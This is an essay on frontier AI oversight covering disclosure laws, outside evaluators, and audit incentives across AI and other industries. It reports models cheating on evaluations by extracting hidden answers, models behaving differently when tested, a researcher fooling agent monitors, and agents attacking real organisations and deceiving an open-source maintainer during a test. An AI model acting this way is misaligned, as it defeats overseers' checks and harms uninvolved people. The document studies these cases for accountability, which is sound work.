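OpenAI also has two frameworks. It describes the first, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of how it manages severe risks. In May 2026 it published the second, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own frameworks.

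The first allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity capability "High", and the Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model acting in ways OpenAI did not intend. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the Preparedness Framework, but accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

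Gallagher responds that OpenAI has acknowledged having no robust way to test for that ability. If so, the lack of evidence for it is not very reassuring. But this criticism of OpenAI's testing does not settle what the framework required.

The second set of allegations followed in September. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a tier from one to three for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

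OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its Preparedness Framework and published the results, which included the highest possible cyber rating for Astra. The Midas Project replies that the framework does not assess loss of control, so the published results leave out one of the four risks. This is the stronger part of the complaint, because the dispute over cyber risk could be about which scale OpenAI used, but there is no result for loss of control on either scale.

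OpenAI disputes the watchdog's allegations. Still, disclosure allowed a small nonprofit to compare the company's promises with its releases within days.

Comparing a company's promises with its conduct is easiest when a promise contains a number. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The precise threshold made the conflict obvious, but xAI released the model anyway.

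### What happened in other industries

The evidence in this part comes from outside AI. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for hygiene, which restaurants display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to pay attention to hygiene. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. For years this was a leading example of disclosure that protects people.

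Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, repeated the analysis with better data, and the most important result, that grading reduced illness, did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades began, so hospital admissions there were likely to fall anyway. The same method also found a similar "effect" in other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading.

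A US law of 1986 created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. When the government first published the figures in 1989, some companies' share prices fell. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by more than 40 per cent in about a decade.

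The actual fall in pollution is less certain, because the factories estimate their own releases. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that measured levels of lead and nitric acid had not fallen as much as the reports implied. Factories also stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount of it, even if they still release some. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

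Data-breach laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information. US states adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Companies may have changed what they do, improving their security to avoid sending embarrassing letters, or the people who received the letters may have protected themselves.

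Disclosure can also change conduct in ways that lawmakers did not want. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example from US food labelling in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. When companies had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. As a result, people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could safely choose.

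### Whether AI reports meet the same conditions

Disclosure seems to work best when readers can compare companies on the same measure. A diner can compare restaurants by letter grade, and an investor can rank factories by pounds of toxic chemicals. But AI developers choose their own risk categories, tests and thresholds, so a hospital comparing OpenAI's "High" with another developer's rating would first have to work out whether the two companies had tested for the same thing.

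Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat their evaluations, so more detail would help. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can look more capable than it is. A common set of tests would make comparison easier, but companies could then train their models specifically to do well on them.

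Readers also need to be able to act on what they learn, as diners can by choosing another restaurant. Businesses that buy AI have some ability to switch suppliers, and the three most transparent companies in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This is consistent with customers being able to demand information, though these companies may differ from the others in many ways. Catastrophic risks are harder to reduce this way, because most of the people an AI-assisted attack would injure are not the developer's customers and cannot protect themselves by switching to a competitor.

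Even readers with a strong interest may get information they cannot use. California's AB 2013 law requires developers to state whether their training data includes copyrighted material. An author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular book learns very little from a yes. Shen and colleagues argue that such authors need a way to search the dataset. They also point to US home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers, and recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can explain them to everyone else. The Midas Project already explains safety frameworks to the public, but it has to persuade a company, its customers or the state to act.

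Finally, companies need to have little opportunity to misreport. County inspectors grade restaurants in Los Angeles, whereas AI developers largely test their own models and decide how to describe the results. Developers may also have reason to be vague, because breaking a disclosure law may be cheaper than complying with it. Shen and colleagues note that a developer that admits to using copyrighted work may invite a lawsuit, while violating AB 2013 is likely to cost it at most $2,500.

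*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is more optimistic about developers' reports on models they use internally. It accepts that a developer could understate the risks if nobody can check, but argues that the temptation is weak because the reports give regulators a written record to use if the claims later prove false. That should discourage outright lies, at least where the developer expects the truth to come out. It does less to prevent developers from running tests that are too easy or failing to look for a risk.

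Disclosures can be inaccurate when officials rarely check them, as with food labels. According to Shen and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994 and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling. SB 53 gives California's officials no express power to run similar checks on AI developers.

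## How outside evaluators test models and companies

Nonprofits, specialist companies and government institutes test developers' AI models, mostly on terms that the developers accept. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much AI models can do on their own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests models before release and has focused on national security since 2025.

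Evaluators test what a model can do, verify what its developer says about it, and audit the organisation that built it. A hospital choosing a model should know which of these an evaluator has done, because a good result in one is weak evidence of a good result in the others.

### Testing what a model can do

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final model and a version without guardrails, as well as the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons.

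METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon is about 11 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure exceeds 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

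METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, which was the most serious risk it examined. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI itself had shared. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

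Other evaluators have the same problem. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also shown that agents' measured capability changes when testers raise the cap on computing power, so a low score may partly reflect a low cap.

AISI considers it significantly harder to test whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity than to test what the model can do. A tester can score a software task by checking whether the program works. To test conduct, they have to invent a believable opportunity for misconduct and then judge how closely it resembles those the model will encounter in use.

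### Verifying what a developer claims

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. To review this argument, METR needed Anthropic's evidence more than it needed the model. METR received non-public material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

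METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

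METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

A verdict of "pass" alone would have hidden the problem with Anthropic's reasoning. This matters because a company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence may not notice when the answer changes. The answer may have started to change by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

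Some reviews involve much less access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with this little access can find gaps in an argument, but they have to rely on the company for the facts.

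### Auditing the organisation

Auditors also judge how the company operates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep access to non-public information. The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company because a model can cause harm without being released, and because a safeguard that works in isolation may fail in the system around it.

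Testing a model alone would not reveal a weakness in the company's monitoring. In METR (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR says they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. METR therefore thinks current models would find the same attack very hard.

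### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

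METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

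METR published its main conclusions on 5 November, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

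As part of the exercise, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic withdrew that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the findings. Four days after the assessment appeared, METR (2026) posted a shorter evaluation of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had included this evaluation in the system card it published about the model. METR had based the evaluation on access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface and some information from the company, and referred readers to the longer assessment for a broader picture.

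METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI then said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### Four levels of assurance

The word "independent" could describe both a quick reading of a company's report and eleven weeks in its offices. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

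- **AAL-1:** The auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company provides, and can speak mainly about a particular system. The authors call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. This is the authors' near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
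- **AAL-3:** The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can also rule out materially significant deception by the company.

According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and it recommends pilots and research to make them so. Until they are feasible, anyone who relies on an audit is trusting that the company has not hidden something important.

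METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1 work. The access METR had during its stay at Anthropic was closer to AAL-2, although it was answering a research question, not judging the company against a standard. The computing check that Anthropic dropped would have brought the stay closer still, because Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see how computing power is allocated.

The proposal comes from people with a stake in it. Brundage works at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models. But the levels would also make it harder for evaluators to oversell their work, since readers of a report labelled AAL-1 would know how much the evaluator took on trust.

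### Why developers limit access

Giving evaluators more access to a model increases how much they could leak. Hurel and colleagues describe three levels of access in a framework written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. With grey-box access, the evaluator sees a limited part of the model's inner workings, such as its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. White-box access includes the model's weights, architecture and training data.

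The framework's Access–Risk Matrix sets six types of access against seven security risks, and gives an indicative severity for each combination. The seven risks are:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended.

An evaluator with black-box access cannot copy the model's weights, but someone could train an imitation on a large collection of the model's answers. If the evaluator has white-box access, one stolen password could expose the weights themselves.

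The severity ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from frontier developers, so they reflect informed judgement, not a count of actual leaks. They also apply only to closed models. Evaluators need no permission to test a model that anyone can download, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that involved neither company.

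Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time, and collecting as little data as possible. For example, if an outside team wanted to study a model's activations for signs that it is concealing its reasoning, the developer could give two named researchers three weeks on its own machines, log what they do, and let them take away only their findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, and also propose using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly.

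Evaluators have to protect secrets too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

These precautions reduce the risk of theft and leaks, but a developer may also worry about helping its competitors or looking bad. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for the redactions in METR's assessment. If an evaluator accepts strict security controls and the developer still refuses access, security becomes a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

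### What a test can miss

Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release, and the developer may still be changing it while they work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

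Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model after release or people start using it differently. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change fastest.

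A model may also end up in situations that nobody thought to test. Finding that a base model cannot help with biological weapons does not show whether a hospital's software built on it will leave out a penicillin allergy. Even specialists in one field leave gaps in their tests. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulations. It concluded that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

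Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere.

### When the test itself creates the risk

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models on simulated networks, where each had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. To measure the most the models could do, it had connected them to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

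In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, told GitHub, which hosted the project, and published an account a week later. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

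Even in California, SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent deceived strangers, not its developer.

There is a strong case that the evaluator, AISI, should answer for the lack of containment. It chose to open the internet connection and was best placed to restrict it. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models improved. It is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and plans to have METR review the incident.

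AISI did not train the model, and nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. In a statement reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic also pointed out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model had been running without its cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access.

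Both points are true, but Anthropic's investigation of the four other incidents makes it hard to blame the test conditions for everything. In those incidents, an outside partner's faulty setup had connected the models to the internet. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident involving Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this severe. It has since set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents.

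It therefore makes sense to divide responsibility by what each party controlled. The evaluator should be responsible for the test environment, and the developer for the model's conduct and for telling evaluators what it knows about that conduct. The maintainer, who agreed to neither the test nor the model, should not have to work out which failed before getting a remedy.

Holding evaluators responsible for every accident could discourage people from testing models. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, provided that evaluators follow established best practices and someone remains liable for any harm. The July incident shows why it matters who sets those practices. According to AISI, the open internet access and disabled filters were common in frontier AI evaluations at the time, so a rule that protected evaluators for following common practice might have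 protected AISI.

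## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditors

From 2028 Illinois will require large frontier developers to be audited every year, and the developers will choose and pay their auditors. Most auditing works this way, and it creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a developer can hire either of two firms at the same price, one known for finding problems and the other for writing clean reports. If the developer hires the second, the first has to become more lenient or lose business, even if nobody offers a bribe.

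The lenient firm can also charge less. Once both sides expect a clean report, careful testing only adds cost and might produce a finding neither side wants.

Auditors also have reasons to report honestly. If one is caught giving a false report, customers and officials may stop trusting it, and a regulator may ban it. But some researchers have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, in which case better incentives would not help much. The best test of whether better incentives help comes from outside AI, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

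### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence.

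Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around two cities and randomly placed about half in a reformed scheme for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

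- **Random assignment:** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common fund. This was enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
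- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the old system, so the researchers could compare what both groups of auditors reported with what was really there.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and they tended to choose numbers just below it. For particulates, a form of air pollution, they put 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent there. The auditors reported 7 per cent of factories over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent.

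The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution where the reform applied, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. This also suggests that auditors can be impartial, at least in work like this.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

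The improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because of how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities. That share was under 10 per cent for readings less than 1.5 times the limit, so factories near the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

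### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. It included too few factories to test random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses separately.

There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped in the reformed group but not in the other. After the colleges back-checked an auditor at a factory in the old system, that auditor's reports from other such factories became more accurate, probably because it realised that someone might check them too.

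Duflo and colleagues also argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone, so a government that copied only the cheapest part could not expect the same result. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher fees without doing better audits. Back-checks would be less effective if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

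Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that a longer trial might have gone less well, for example if the back-checkers had started colluding with the auditors. AI audits are also harder to check, because a second evaluator cannot repeat a frontier model test as easily as a college can take another water sample. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a result can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating, so two honest evaluators could disagree widely. Anyone checking an AI auditor would therefore have to review its methods and records as well as repeat some tests.

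### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. The state does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and a developer can use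 the same one every year.

The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main disclosure rules, which cover the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and misleading statements. The audit does not directly cover the separate duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, though the safety framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

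Suppose a developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, and the developer skips it for one model. The auditor must describe the lapse if it is material, explain the developer's reasons and make any recommendations for improvement. If the promise were vague, the auditor might have nothing to report. The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. This assessment could reveal problems that a literal reading of the framework would miss.

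The developer has to provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but could make it harder for the auditor to prove later what it saw.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The report names the people who did the audit, describes their methods and the kinds of information they saw, and discloses any conflicts of interest. The Act gives officials no express right to the unredacted version. But any unredacted copy they do receive is exempt from public records requests, so legislators apparently thought officials might obtain one.

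The attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that skips its audit, but the Act contains no penalty for an auditor that does a bad one.

### What California decided

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both signed on 9 September 2026, set rules for who can be an officially recognised evaluator and how auditors must behave, but neither requires developers to be audited.

SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and the criteria for granting and withdrawing this status. The law sets no date for the first auditor to receive it. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

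The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses when deciding if it qualifies. A verification organisation may accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

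These audits are voluntary. SB 813 expressly says that nobody has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

An early draft, from March 2025, gave companies a much stronger reason to volunteer. Private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications, and certification would have been an affirmative defence to claims for injury or property damage. It could have defeated a claim even if the injured person proved every part of it, except in cases of intentional misconduct. If the product that left out the patient's penicillin allergy had been certified at the time, the company could have defeated her claim with the certificate, however careless it had been.

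The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear the loss. The certifying bodies would also have audited their own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, opposed the draft.

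The final law left out the defence. Instead, it makes an audit that follows an officially identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The company can tell the court that it had the audit, but the patient can still argue that the audit never tested for missing allergies.

Legislators also dropped a more ambitious plan for official standards. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January draft that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. By June, the bill called for the commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has no commission and directs the agency to consider existing standards.

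AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. Its text, as posted by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), requires the same agency to open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Illinois's first audits could happen a year before California's register opens.

Registered auditors cannot review their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though a reasonable fee does not count as such an interest. An individual cannot audit a former employer's system within 12 months of being materially responsible for it, or negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can write a favorable report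 and start negotiating for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 requires auditors to give the company a report that lists any deficiencies, explains what they could not examine and states whether the company followed its own safety rules. The bill does not require anyone to publish the report. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

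### How the laws compare with Gujarat's reform

| Feature | Gujarat's reform | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for large frontier developers | No | No, but auditors must register |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | The company | The company |
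| How is the fee set? | A flat rate that covers the work | By agreement, but not tied to the result | At market rates, but not tied to the result | "Reasonable compensation" |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, for 20 per cent of readings | No | No | Not routinely, but the agency can investigate complaints |
| Do accurate auditors earn more? | Yes, in the second year | No | No | No |
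| Can auditors lose their status? | Yes | No state approval to lose | Yes | Yes |

Neither state has adopted any of the four parts of Gujarat's reform. The American rules are closer to the system that the reform replaced, in which companies hired their own auditors and the state could punish dishonest ones. Banning fees that depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but it does not stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the next year.

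The 29 per cent rate of false audits may not apply to AI. Illinois's reports will be public, apart from redactions, so researchers and journalists can criticise weak ones. Some evaluators also care a great deal about their reputation for independence, and METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic. But such evaluators help only if developers choose them.

A state could adopt parts of the Gujarat model. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment is harder, because a new auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. For complicated businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. Back-checks might be the easiest part to adopt first. A state institute could choose one or two findings from each audit, without warning, and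 examine the evidence behind them. It would need access to unredacted records, and Illinois does not guarantee its officials that access.

### New York City's experience with compulsory AI audits

Since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Many of these deployers buy their tools from other companies. The auditor compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

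In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tools. The law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

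The city's enforcement did not resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The city's hotline misrouted most of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools.

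The comptroller had in effect back-checked the regulator instead of the auditors, and found a similar gap between what was reported and what a second look showed. Illinois will probably avoid one of New York's problems. Its law defines large frontier developers by computing power and revenue, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed with it, so people will notice if a listed company publishes no audit.

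### An older audit that changed products

Audits have changed AI products. The clearest example dates from 2018, when researchers published the error rates of three companies' programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the programs again after the companies had released new versions. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent, IBM's from 34.7 to 17.0 and Face++'s from 34.5 to 4.1.

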